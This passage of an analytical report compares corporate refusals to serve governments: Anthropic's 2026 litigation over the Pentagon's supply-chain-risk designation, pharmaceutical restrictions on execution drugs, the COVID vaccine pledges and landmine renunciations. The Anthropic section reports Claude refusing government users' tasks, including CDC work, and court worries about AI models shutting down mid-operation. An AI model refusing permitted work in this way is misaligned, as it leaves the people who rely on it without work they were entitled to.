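The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but called its interests "primarily financial in nature", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. They weighed those interests against the danger of judges managing the military's access to AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The section 4713 exclusion therefore stayed in force while the injunction blocked the other exclusion.

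The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in the final ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Anthropic had argued that the 2018 law requires ill intent, because Congress wrote it to guard against hostile states and other bad actors. The majority instead relied on the ordinary meaning of the law's verbs. It took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Neither definition involves motive, and CCIA quotes the majority as saying that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

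Under those definitions, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and it denies the user a function whenever Claude refuses. The majority noted that Anthropic admits building in such restrictions and that they had stopped government users' tasks more than once. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. Given those facts and the deference that judges give the military on security, the majority found "ample support" for the exclusion.

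Lin had given the same kind of evidence much less weight. The refusals described in her judgment happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation came from an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

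The majority still has a reasonable argument. If software refuses an order mid-operation, the commander is in the same trouble whether the supplier is a foreign spy or a conscientious American company. Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The wording of the 2018 law also somewhat supports the majority, since it refers to "any person" where section 3252 refers to "an adversary".

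Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Using the same rules of interpretation and the law's legislative history, she concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts" by deception. She also objected that the majority's definitions were too broad in practice, because under them any supplier "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department finds unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

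That objection is hard to answer because every software company controls how its product works and declines to offer some functions, so the majority's definitions could describe almost any supplier. In practice, only the department's own judgement about which restrictions are unreasonable would limit the law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

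Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, so the judges did not split along party lines. Henderson had said at the May hearing that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" by the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

### A penalty for the refusal or for the publicity?

The appeals court also rejected the retaliation claim. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but saw no causal link between them. It relied on the order of events, in reasoning reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department gave it a contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's critical essay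 in January. The department acted only after Anthropic refused the clause.

Lin drew the opposite conclusion from largely the same timeline. The usage restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and Hegseth raised a designation only after newspapers had reported the dispute. Meanwhile, Michael continued to negotiate in private. To Lin, this suggested that officials could accept the company's bargaining position but wanted to punish its public stance.

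Timing alone can't settle the question, because Anthropic refused the demand and criticised it in the same public statement on 26 February. Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier supports the appeals court's view, since he offered to spare the company if it accepted the clause. But the government later told Lin's court that it feared tampering with future models "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that accepting the clause would not have removed the supposed risk.

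The breadth of the measures is better evidence of punishment. The Pentagon's wish for unrestricted military software can explain why it stopped buying Claude, but not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop too. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the section 4713 exclusion, which is the easiest of the measures to explain as a purchasing decision. Most plausibly, Anthropic lost its place in the Pentagon's supply chain because it refused, and anger at its public stance explains much of the rest. If so, publicity can increase a company's losses from refusing by embarrassing the customer, even as it makes backing down harder.

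On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. On that date, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, noting that in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

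### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

Within days of the designation, the department's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal. The District Court dates the order to 5 March, while the appeals court's opinion gives 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Officials were to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, or by early September. The order also covered contractors' work for the department.

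The job took longer than that. In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of the month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). That doesn't confirm that the removal is complete, but it shows that the department could replace Claude for most of this work within about six months, even though Michael had called the product deeply embedded. Even if Anthropic wins on rehearing, it might not regain much of the work, since no court has ordered the department to buy Claude.

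### What the refusal cost

The contract was the smallest of the possible losses, worth at most $100 million a year over its two years. Accounts differ on whether the department formally ended it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the department cancelled its contracts with the company, but the government argued in the California case that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. The difference matters little in practice if the work has moved to other suppliers.

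The threat to Anthropic's other business was far larger. The company said in sworn evidence in California that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be twenty times the most the contract could earn Anthropic in a year.

Much less of that loss is documented. Before the injunction, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner, whose contract was worth several million dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships across the industry, but gave no total.

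Reuters reported in September that Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions in lost business. The estimate of billions in the California case was a forecast of what Anthropic would lose if all the measures took effect. Lin blocked the broadest ones after 27 days, so the estimate doesn't show how much Anthropic actually lost.

The government cited reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing, and argued that the company's valuation had also risen. Lin gave the revenue reports little weight because the injunction was protecting the company by then. Growth in those months suggests that Anthropic could do without the Pentagon, but it is weak evidence of whether the company could have survived a boycott by every military contractor. It also does not show how fast the company would have grown without the dispute.

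Anthropic's business with the rest of the government collapsed and then partly recovered. On 27 February the government's personnel office blocked Claude, and its central purchasing agency announced it was suspending all Anthropic models. Within a week the Treasury had removed Claude and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended it. The agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile issued stop-work orders.

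By April, however, senior White House officials were discussing cooperation with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity work. News reports cited in Lin's judgment said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The National Security Agency belongs to the Department of Defense, so part of the department that had declared Anthropic a security risk was reportedly adopting its new model within weeks. Evidently, a supplier can keep some government business through a very public quarrel if it has something the government badly wants, though one whose product is easier to replace probably wouldn't get the same treatment.

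Any gain in public standing is harder to measure. The appeals court's opinion lists fifteen outside briefs in support of Anthropic and one in support of the government. Anthropic's supporters included employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. Support from rivals' employees may help Anthropic compete for engineers. But the briefs don't show that its reputation won it customers, and better models alone could explain its revenue growth. Anthropic itself told the courts that the designation had damaged its reputation.

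### What the rulings mean for other suppliers

Both courts accept that the department can buy elsewhere, but they differ on what else it may do to a supplier that refuses. Neither court said that a supplier must sell to the military without conditions, or that a use restriction is illegal.

While the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, it governs every exclusion under section 4713, because no other court can hear a challenge to one. The law gives the power to agency heads generally, not only the defence secretary, and they could use it against a company that had acted openly and in good faith. The agency head must still state in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, so a company doesn't automatically become a supply chain risk by putting a restriction in a contract. But judges who defer to the agency on national security are unlikely to examine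 that statement very closely.

The ruling creates a problem for suppliers that want their limits to work. Customers have little reason to fear a sudden refusal if a limit exists only in writing. A limit trained into the model or enforced with a filter can stop a forbidden use, and for the same reason it can count as manipulation and denial. OpenAI's filters seem to fit the majority's definitions as well as Anthropic's training does. The main difference is that the department agreed to OpenAI's terms, though it could change its mind.

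Joel Thayer, who filed the only brief supporting the government, defends this result. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement for the America First Policy Institute, he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses after the military has come to depend on it. The distinction is sensible, but the department could already act on it through ordinary procurement.

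The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to order a general boycott, so a company that refuses a military use should be able to keep its unrelated commercial customers, at least in law. Anthropic needed a court order to secure even that protection, and a smaller firm might have run out of money or customers while it waited. Lin also noted that the department has broad discretion over which contractors it hires, so it could enforce a boycott by quietly passing over companies that do business with a supplier it dislikes. A contractor that suspected this would struggle to prove it and might drop the supplier to be safe.

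## Drug makers, executions and pandemic vaccines

Drug makers have refused to supply American executions since 2011, and there is no public record of a state retaliating as the Pentagon did against Anthropic. The states want small amounts of cheap drugs a few times a year, so refusing them costs a large company almost nothing. The case is therefore a weak test of whether commitments survive pressure, and is more useful as a long record of companies trying to control how governments use products bought from resellers.

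### Hospira leaves and Lundbeck writes letters

For years most states executed prisoners with three drugs: an anaesthetic, a paralytic and potassium chloride, which stops the heart. The usual anaesthetic was sodium thiopental, and its only American maker was Hospira. The Intercept's *Pfizer's Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs* reports that Hospira stopped production in August 2009, when a supplier stopped making an ingredient, and planned to resume it in Italy.

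Italian officials would allow Hospira to make sodium thiopental in Italy only if it controlled the drug "all the way to the ultimate end user", according to the company's statement in *Hospira To Stop Manufacturing Sodium Thiopental* (2011). The Catholic movement Sant'Egidio and the British human rights organisation Reprieve had lobbied the officials. Hospira consulted its wholesalers and concluded that it couldn't keep the drug from prisons. It left the market in January 2011 because it feared liability in Italy.

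Hospira said it had never condoned the use of its drug in executions, but its exit from the market was hardly a case of a promise surviving pressure, because one government's legal threat outweighed other governments' small orders. The exit also took the drug away from hospitals. Most had moved to newer anaesthetics, but the American Society of Anesthesiologists still considered thiopental a first choice in many cases, according to AORN's *Anesthesiologists "Extremely Troubled" by Sodium Thiopental Shortage*.

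States switched to pentobarbital, whose only US supplier was the Danish company Lundbeck. Lundbeck wrote to prisons in 11 states demanding that they stop using it in executions, and none had replied by May 2011, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Sole Provider of New Drug for U.S. Executions Faces Ethical Dilemma*. The prisons bought from distributors, so they had promised Lundbeck nothing and had little reason to reply.

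Lundbeck could have left the market, as Hospira did, but doctors use pentobarbital to treat seizures that can kill. The company cited a survey of more than 200 US doctors and pharmacists, 90% of whom said that losing its brand, Nembutal, would compromise emergency treatment (PharmaTimes' *Lundbeck moves to stop use of Nembutal for executions in USA*). It also argued that its Danish headquarters couldn't control a drug made in its American plant, according to *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (2012). The concern for patients was serious, but the argument about headquarters was weaker, since Lundbeck changed the whole distribution system within months.

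Meanwhile a large group of doctors wrote in The Lancet that they were "appalled at the inaction of Lundbeck". Reprieve proposed a way to keep supplying hospitals while refusing prisons, and Lundbeck adopted it on 1 July 2011, five months after learning how states were using the drug.

### How distribution control works

Several distributors sold Nembutal to any customer with the right licences for controlled substances until Lundbeck replaced them with a single specialty pharmacy programme (Lundbeck, 2011). Buyers had to sign a form stating that the drug was for their own use and that they would not make it available for executions or redistribute it without written permission. Lundbeck then reviewed every order before shipment and turned down prisons in states that were carrying out executions.

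Checking every order is practical for a drug with few users. Pfizer had a harder job. It had never been known to supply executions, but in 2015 it bought Hospira, which made several drugs that states used or wanted to use. In May 2016 it restricted seven of them. WFAE's *Pfizer To Stop Selling Drugs For Use In Lethal Injections* lists three paralytics (pancuronium, rocuronium and vecuronium bromide), two sedatives or anaesthetics (midazolam and propofol), the painkiller hydromorphone, and potassium chloride. Hospitals use some of these every day, so the system that Pfizer (2016) announced relied more on its buyers:

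1. Pfizer sells the seven products only to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct purchasers.
2. Those buyers agree not to resell them to prisons for use in lethal injections.
3. Government buyers certify that the drugs are for prescribed patient care, and that they will not pass them to anyone else.
4. Pfizer monitors distribution and acts when it finds a breach.

The second and third steps mean that a vial can reach an execution chamber only if somebody has broken a promise, been deceived or stolen it. Records can then help the manufacturer check whether it made the drug. Hikma, which makes pentobarbital, told NBC News that details on an invoice showed the drugs Idaho had bought were not Hikma's.

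The system is weak because it relies on the honesty of the buyer with the most reason to lie. In 2014, a Louisiana hospital sent prison officials 20 vials of hydromorphone without knowing what they wanted them for. A promise from the hospital not to resell the drug would have helped only if someone there had asked how the officials planned to use it. A drug maker also can't disable a vial after selling it, whereas a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can cut off a user.

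The 2016 policy was also more specific than the one it replaced. Pfizer's policy from the previous autumn had referred to restricting "unintended uses", according to The Day's *Pfizer says it is tightening restrictions on its drugs*. The new one named the products and the forbidden use, so wholesalers could tell which sales to refuse.

### How little money was at stake

The market for execution drugs was tiny. The United States carried out an average of 55 executions a year in the decade to 2010, according to *Hospira to stop making lethal injection* (2011). California's prison department estimated that the drugs cost $4,193 per execution. At that price, annual sales for all the manufacturers together would have been about $231,000.

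That estimate is rough because states buy spare doses and some pay more per dose. Missouri paid as much as $8,000 for one, according to KSL's *Execution drug cost quadruples for Texas prisons*. Even doubled, the total would be less than a thousandth of 1% of Pfizer's 2016 revenue of about $53 billion. In the earlier model of a single demand, M was close to zero, and T was also small as long as no state threatened a company's other business.

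The costs of continuing to sell were much larger. Reprieve's *Helping pharmaceutical companies stop their medicines being used to kill* warned manufacturers about investors and about lawsuits, such as one against Hospira by the family of a man executed in Ohio. It cited a "$70 million hit" to the drug maker Mylan, referring to a German fund manager's sale of its Mylan shares. Someone else bought the shares, so Mylan didn't lose $70 million, but the holding was worth about 300 times the estimated annual market for execution drugs.

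European governments added legal pressure. Britain restricted exports of thiopental in late 2010, and the German industry agreed to block sales for executions after the health minister appealed to it, as Stafford reported in Chemistry World. In December 2011 the European Union began to require permission for exports of thiopental and pentobarbital, so that governments could block those meant for executions. Refusing was then partly a legal duty for European exporters. Lundbeck made its pentobarbital in Kansas and Pfizer is American, so their restrictions are better evidence about voluntary commitments.

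The threat of export controls once made a state back down. Missouri planned to use propofol in an execution in October 2013. A German company, Fresenius Kabi, supplied most of the propofol in American hospitals, and doctors feared that the execution would lead Europe to restrict exports. Governor Jay Nixon called off the execution, and Missouri switched to pentobarbital. A company usually depends on its powerful customers, but here the state depended on the company for its hospitals' supply of propofol, which was far more important than executions.

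### Why rivals joined

Within about three years of Lundbeck's change, Reprieve had persuaded more than a dozen manufacturers to impose controls. After Pfizer's announcement, Reprieve counted 25, which matches BioSpace's report that Pfizer was joining 24 others. Maya Foa, who led the campaign, told The Intercept that Pfizer was much easier to work with than Lundbeck because other companies had by then figured out how to impose controls.

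Each drug maker that refused to supply executions made things worse for those that had not, whereas in most markets a supplier that refuses a customer hands business to its rivals. Reprieve warned the remaining companies that they could become the states' "go-to" suppliers and be named in every report of a botched execution, and the sales would bring in very little money to make up for that. This helps explain why the joint refusal held among large manufacturers without any formal agreement or penalty. A military contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars would give the last willing seller a much stronger reason to stay in the market.

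The Death Penalty Information Center's *Pfizer Announces Restrictions to Keep States From Using Its Medicines in Executions* notes that an association of compounding pharmacies also opposed its members' participation in executions. Compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order under looser rules than manufacturers, became a main source of execution drugs anyway, since one willing pharmacy was enough to supply a state.

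### How states got around the manufacturers

Prisons first got around Lundbeck's restriction on pentobarbital by using stock they already had, since the company could review only new orders. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* cites a count of 17 executions using the drug by the time Lundbeck announced the restriction, and a campaign website's count of 36 by the middle of November. Ohio kept using pentobarbital until its supply ran short in the autumn of 2013.

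Arizona, Georgia and California obtained thiopental that came from Dream Pharma, a wholesaler operating from the back of a London driving school. Federal agents seized Georgia's supply in 2011. Idaho officials chartered planes and carried thousands of dollars in cash to buy execution drugs from pharmacies in Utah and Washington, according to KFF Health News' *States Try to Obscure Execution Details as Drugmakers Hinder Lethal Injection*.

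Local pharmacies were easier to use but sensitive to publicity. When Texas records identified the Woodlands Compounding Pharmacy as a supplier in 2013, its owner complained of hate mail and asked the state to return the drugs. In 2014 an Oklahoma pharmacy backed out of supplying Missouri after a prisoner's lawyers sued it. Missouri found another pharmacy, refused to name it and went ahead with the execution, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A Drug Company Tried to Block the Use of Pentobarbital in Executions* reported.

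Secrecy laws dealt with that problem. Georgia made suppliers' identities a "confidential state secret" in 2013, and every state that has carried out an execution since 2010 now has a secrecy law or policy, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Documents Reveal Texas Has Spent More Than $775,000*. Officials say these rules protect suppliers from violence. The center says researchers have found no credible threats against anyone involved, although the Woodlands owner's hate mail suggests that named suppliers face unpleasant attention.

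Whatever their purpose, the laws reduce p, the chance that a supplier's audience finds out what it has sold. A pharmacy may be willing to supply drugs for an execution only if it can stay anonymous. The laws also keep manufacturers from learning whether a state has their drugs, which weakens the fourth step in Pfizer's system.

### When companies sued

Several companies went to court, with mixed results, after finding that a state had got past their controls. In July 2016, two months after Pfizer announced its restriction, the distributor McKesson sold Pfizer's vecuronium bromide to Arkansas's prison department. Pfizer said it had not known about the sale, and McKesson said the department had misled it. In April 2017, McKesson won a temporary order against use of the drug, but the Arkansas Supreme Court lifted the order, and the state executed four men in eight days.

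Alvogen did better in Nevada, where a judge stopped the state from using the company's midazolam in July 2018, hours before a planned execution. Alvogen had argued that the state obtained the drug by subterfuge, and Nevada eventually agreed to return it. A month after the Nevada order, Fresenius Kabi asked a federal judge to stop Nebraska from using drugs that it believed were its own. The judge refused, giving more weight to the state's interest in carrying out its law than to the company's reputation, and the execution took place.

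These cases show why a clause in a wholesaler's contract may not be enough to keep a drug out of executions. A state that buys from the wholesaler has no contract with the manufacturer, so the manufacturer has to persuade a judge that the state deceived someone or has no right to keep the drug. The manufacturer also has to act before the execution date, often without knowing whose drug the state has.

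### Supply in 2025 and 2026

Manufactured pentobarbital still reaches prisons. The two companies that make the drug in the United States, Hikma and Sagent, object to its use in executions. Hikma has written to states every year for about eight years, and Sagent warned Idaho in 2024 that drugs diverted in breach of its controls might be counterfeit or contaminated. But some of Texas's vials carried manufacturers' expiry dates rather than the "beyond-use" dates that compounding pharmacies give. Texas used one such batch in four executions in 2024 and 2025. The state redacted the source, so it isn't clear who broke or evaded the controls.

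States now pay a lot for these drugs. The table's figures for Texas and Idaho come from the Death Penalty Information Center's 2025 article, and the Tennessee figure comes from the Center's *Newly Obtained Records Reveal Tennessee Spent $1.2 Million for Lethal Injection Drugs* (2026). The Indiana total comes from Smith's *New records show additional Indiana dollars paid for last round* (2026).

| State | Period | Spending | What became of the drugs |
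|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | October 2024 to autumn 2025 | More than $775,000 | Enough for up to eight executions |
| Indiana | To February 2026 | At least $1.275 million | Two doses costing $600,000 expired unused |
| Idaho | 2023 to 2025 | $200,000 | All expired unused |
| Tennessee | January 2023 to October 2026 | Nearly $1.2 million | The state used pentobarbital in a failed execution in September 2026 |

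Texas paid about $97,000 for each execution that its purchases could supply, 23 times California's old estimate. That price gives a middleman a strong reason to cheat, but it is still unlikely to tempt a large manufacturer. At Texas's price, 55 executions a year would bring in $5.3 million, about 0.01% of Pfizer's 2016 revenue.

Tennessee tried to execute Christa Pike on 30 September 2026, but she was still alive after two doses of pentobarbital. The governor ordered an outside review and said another scheduled execution would not take place that year, according to ABC News' *The drug used in Tennessee's failed execution has come under past scrutiny* (2026). The failure doesn't show that the drug was bad. Indiana executed Jeffrey Weisheit in November although his lawyers and some legislators had asked for a pause over the state's drug supplier, as the center reported in *Jeffrey Weisheit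 Executed Despite Urging of Attorneys and State Lawmakers* (2026).

The federal government has taken the states' side. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to make sure that states with capital punishment have enough drugs for lethal injection. The Justice Department's *Reviving the Federal Death Penalty and Lifting the Moratorium on Federal Executions* (2025) directed the federal prison service to work with states on supplies. In April 2026, the department restored its pentobarbital protocol, which the first Trump administration had used for 13 executions, and ordered the prison service to add other methods, including the firing squad. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Department of Justice Releases Memo Calling for Expansion of Federal Death Penalty* notes that the accompanying report partly blamed a public campaign against drug suppliers.

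The federal government could put the manufacturers to a much harder test. It approves their drugs and pays for a large share of them, so it could make threats that no state prison department could. Its public response to shortages so far has been to find drugs elsewhere or use another execution method.

### What the refusal did to executions

The manufacturers' restrictions have lasted. Lundbeck's even survived a change of owner, since the company that bought Nembutal in December 2011 was to continue the distribution programme. It seems fair to say that a state is pressing for a restriction's removal when it keeps buying the drug despite the maker's letters and fights in court to use it. On that reading, the restrictions count as commitments kept under pressure, but the pressure was mild, because states that could get drugs from a pharmacy or a middleman had little reason to make Pfizer change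 its policy.

The effect on executions was smaller and less consistent. The restrictions helped end the old three-drug method in many states and made the replacement far more expensive. In Ohio, the governor halted executions in 2020 because the state couldn't find drugs. Nationally, executions fell to 20 in 2016, but courts and juries were also turning away from the death penalty. The number rose above 40 again in 2025.

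Some states changed their method of execution. Alabama and Louisiana have used nitrogen gas, and Idaho made the firing squad its main method in July 2026, partly because drugs were hard to get. In October the Pentagon announced a firing squad execution for December, the military's first since the Second World War (Treisman, 2026, *Trump approved the military's 1st firing squad execution since WWII. Why now?*). The announcement came days after Tennessee's failure, though the timing alone doesn't establish a connection.

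The refusal may also have made some deaths worse. States that lost their usual drugs tried untested mixtures, and in 2014 Arizona took about two hours and 15 doses to kill Joseph Wood. The states chose those mixtures and could have waited. But a company that wants to prevent suffering has to consider what a determined buyer will use instead. The substitute matters less if the company only wants to keep its own medicine out of executions.

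### Nine vaccine makers promise to wait

During the COVID-19 pandemic, drug makers made a joint pledge under pressure from a much larger customer. On 8 September 2020, the chief executives of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GSK, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi promised to seek approval or emergency authorisation for a vaccine only after a Phase 3 trial had shown it was safe and effective. Phase 3 is the last and largest stage of testing, with tens of thousands of volunteers in the case of these vaccines.

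The US government had already ordered hundreds of millions of doses, including 100 million from Pfizer and BioNTech for $1.95 billion. Trump had repeatedly suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November. Many people feared his administration would push one through early, because the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had recently authorised two COVID-19 treatments on weak evidence.

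The companies kept the promise, and none of the nine sought US authorisation before it had Phase 3 results. Pfizer's trial plan had allowed a first analysis after 32 infections, but the company skipped it after talks with the FDA, and its first analysis covered 94. Pfizer announced the result on 9 November and applied for authorisation on 20 November. Moderna applied ten days later. Trump accused Pfizer and the FDA of holding back the good news until after the election.

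The joint promise to wait removed much of the pressure to be first. A company that applied early might have won a few weeks of sales and the president's gratitude. But because all the leading Western developers had made the promise, the government had no obvious alternative if one refused to apply early. A bad vaccine from one company would also have made people distrust the others, so each company's reputation was partly what Williamson calls a hostage, in this case to the others' conduct. This gave the companies a shared interest in policing the promise.

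The pledge's wording also helped. It tied an application to a particular kind of trial, which outsiders could check, and required only a short delay. The government's orders would still be there in December, so keeping the promise only postponed revenue.

It is unclear how much the pledge achieved, because the FDA soon imposed a similar rule. On 6 October, despite White House resistance, it published a standard that called for a median of two months' follow-up after volunteers' last dose. Pfizer could not have met that standard before the election, with or without the pledge. The pledge may have made it easier for the FDA to resist the White House, but nothing in the public record proves it. Trump asked the companies for speed, but there is no public record of him asking them to withdraw the pledge.

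### Moderna's promise "while the pandemic continues"

On 8 October 2020, a month after the joint statement, Moderna made its own promise that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against companies making vaccines to fight the pandemic. It also offered to license the patents for the period afterwards. It didn't say who would decide when the pandemic had ended.

Moderna narrowed the promise on 7 March 2022, more than a year before the World Health Organization ended its global emergency in May 2023. It said it would never enforce the patents over vaccines made for use in 92 low- and middle-income countries, but elsewhere it expected companies to respect them and take licences on commercial terms. In August 2022 Moderna sued Pfizer and BioNTech in the United States and Germany, seeking nothing for sales before 8 March 2022.

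The pledge counts as narrowed without known customer pressure. Moderna had an obvious commercial motive. Pfizer sold about $37.8 billion of its COVID-19 vaccine in 2022, and a 1% royalty on half of that would be worth about $190 million. Keeping the original pledge would have cost Moderna hundreds of times the annual value of the execution-drug market.

The High Court in London ruled in July 2024 that Moderna had been free to withdraw its 2020 promise, so the promise gave Pfizer and BioNTech no defence for sales after 7 March 2022. The court upheld one of the two patents in dispute, which made the companies liable for infringing it after that date. A court in Düsseldorf also found for Moderna in March 2025. In the United States, a judge paused the case in 2024 while the patent office reviewed the patents, which left the meaning of the promise undecided there.

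The vague end date let Moderna argue that circumstances had changed, though the World Health Organization still considered the emergency under way. With a precise date, it would have looked much more like a breach when Moderna narrowed its promise. A date might not have changed the result in London, where the problem was that Moderna could withdraw the promise. Pfizer and BioNTech would have been safer with a signed licence for a fixed period.

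## Arms makers, landmines, cluster weapons and armed robots

Drug makers could refuse to supply drugs for executions because those sales were a tiny part of their business. Arms makers sell mainly to governments, so refusing a government should cost them more. Some have still promised to give up a particular weapon, but usually when few customers were ordering it.

### The companies behind the landmine

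In the mid-1990s no American company made an antipersonnel landmine from start to finish. The Pentagon contracted with one large firm, which bought parts from many others, and workers often assembled the mines in government-owned factories. The public knew little about the smaller suppliers until Human Rights Watch, which was campaigning for a ban, found their invoices in the records of a lawsuit against Accudyne, a Wisconsin mine maker. Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997) names 47 companies that had supplied mines, their parts or the systems that scatter them.

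The organisation wrote to all 47, warned them that campaigners would target the companies it named, and asked them to renounce any future part in making antipersonnel mines. Seventeen agreed, 17 refused in writing and 13 sent no written reply.

Motorola agreed first. A documentary filmed in 1995 had shown a Khmer Rouge guerrilla in Cambodia opening a Chinese mine that contained a Motorola chip. The company's audit later confirmed that its parts were in American mines too. In July 1996 Motorola promised to do "everything reasonably possible" to avoid knowingly selling parts for antipersonnel mines, and it sent its plants a 40-page manual on the new policy. Several smaller suppliers copied the promise almost word for word.

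"Knowingly" was an important qualification because many of the parts also went into household appliances, and a company that sells through distributors may never learn where its parts end up. Raytheon, which refused to sign anything, said it understood the "flexibility" of Motorola's statement. Some small firms made promises that were easier to check. Plastic Products, in Minnesota, said it would stop moulding mine parts and return the tooling to Accudyne. ASC Capacitors stopped making the component that had gone into mines and said it would accept no new orders for it.

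Human Rights Watch also counted some much weaker statements as renunciations. Hughes Aircraft said it had "no intention" of being involved with mines. The defence contractor AAI said much the same, then asked Human Rights Watch to remove it from the list of companies that had renounced mines. Sometimes the only difference between companies that renounced mines and those that refused to was whether they were willing to be listed.

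The companies that refused gave several reasons. Alliant Techsystems, the largest contractor, argued that its mines destroyed themselves after a set period and had not contributed to the world's landmine problem. CAPCO, a Colorado supplier, repeated Alliant's arguments and said it would support any self-destructing mines the government considered necessary. Quantic Industries called mines a political decision and wished the campaigners luck with public officials. The component maker Vishay said it couldn't control what customers did with standard parts, so a promise would be pointless. Raytheon and Parlex said they generally avoided broad statements about future business.

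### Who renounced and who refused

Resource dependence theory predicts that the companies earning most from mines would refuse. The table shows Pentagon landmine contracts from 1985 to 1995 for some of the larger companies, as listed by Human Rights Watch. The amounts include anti-tank mines because the Pentagon's records mostly didn't separate them from anti-personnel mines. They leave out what suppliers earned by selling parts to other contractors.

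| Company | Contracts | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alliant Techsystems | $336.5 million | Refused |
| Accudyne (owned by Alliant) | About $150 million | Refused |
| Olin Ordnance (through Aerojet, which it bought) | $86.2 million | Renounced |
| Hughes Aircraft | $58.6 million | Renounced |
| Lockheed Martin | About $53.3 million | Refused |
| Dyno Nobel | $45.7 million | Renounced |
| Nomura Enterprise | $21.5 million | Refused |
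| Ensign-Bickford | $15.1 million | Refused |
| General Electric | $0.7 million | Refused |

The theory fits Alliant well. It was the only company to lobby hard against a US moratorium on mine exports, which it said could cost American producers $500 million to $650 million in sales. But excluding Alliant and Accudyne, the companies in the table that refused to renounce mines had about $91 million in contracts, less than half the $190 million held by those that did. Human Rights Watch also found no sign that mines were a significant share of any company's income. A company's total military business might explain its answer better, but the investigation didn't compare the companies by that measure.

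Exposure to consumers also doesn't clearly separate the companies that renounced mines from those that refused. Motorola, which renounced them, was a household name, but so was General Electric, which refused even though its mine contracts were tiny compared with its annual sales of $79 billion. General Electric's reluctance seems to have had more to do with its past business. An Italian mine maker said General Electric subsidiaries had supplied enough plastic and rubber for 1.6 million antipersonnel mines, and General Electric would discuss only its current contracts. Among the little-known makers of electronic components, Kemet and AVX renounced mines, while Vishay and Allen-Bradley did not.

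Ownership made a clear difference in one case. Dyno Nobel at first reserved the right to supply mine parts again in "unforeseeable and demonstrably legitimate" circumstances. Its majority owner was the Norwegian government, which had banned mine production at home. When Norwegian journalists asked whether the government would let an American subsidiary avoid that ban, Dyno Nobel dropped the reservation within days.

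Human Rights Watch was reporting on its own campaign, and it said all 30 companies that didn't renounce had rejected its appeal, including the 13 that sent no written reply. Its list of suppliers is more reliable than its account of their motives, because the list is based on invoices and Pentagon records. It also quoted the companies' objections at length.

### Promises with no orders to refuse

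The companies promised to give up business that was already ending, so no buyer was pressing them to break the promise. A 1994 Pentagon document showed no plans to buy antipersonnel mines through the 2004 fiscal year. Human Rights Watch believed that production had stopped in November 1996, while Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* dates the last production to 1997.

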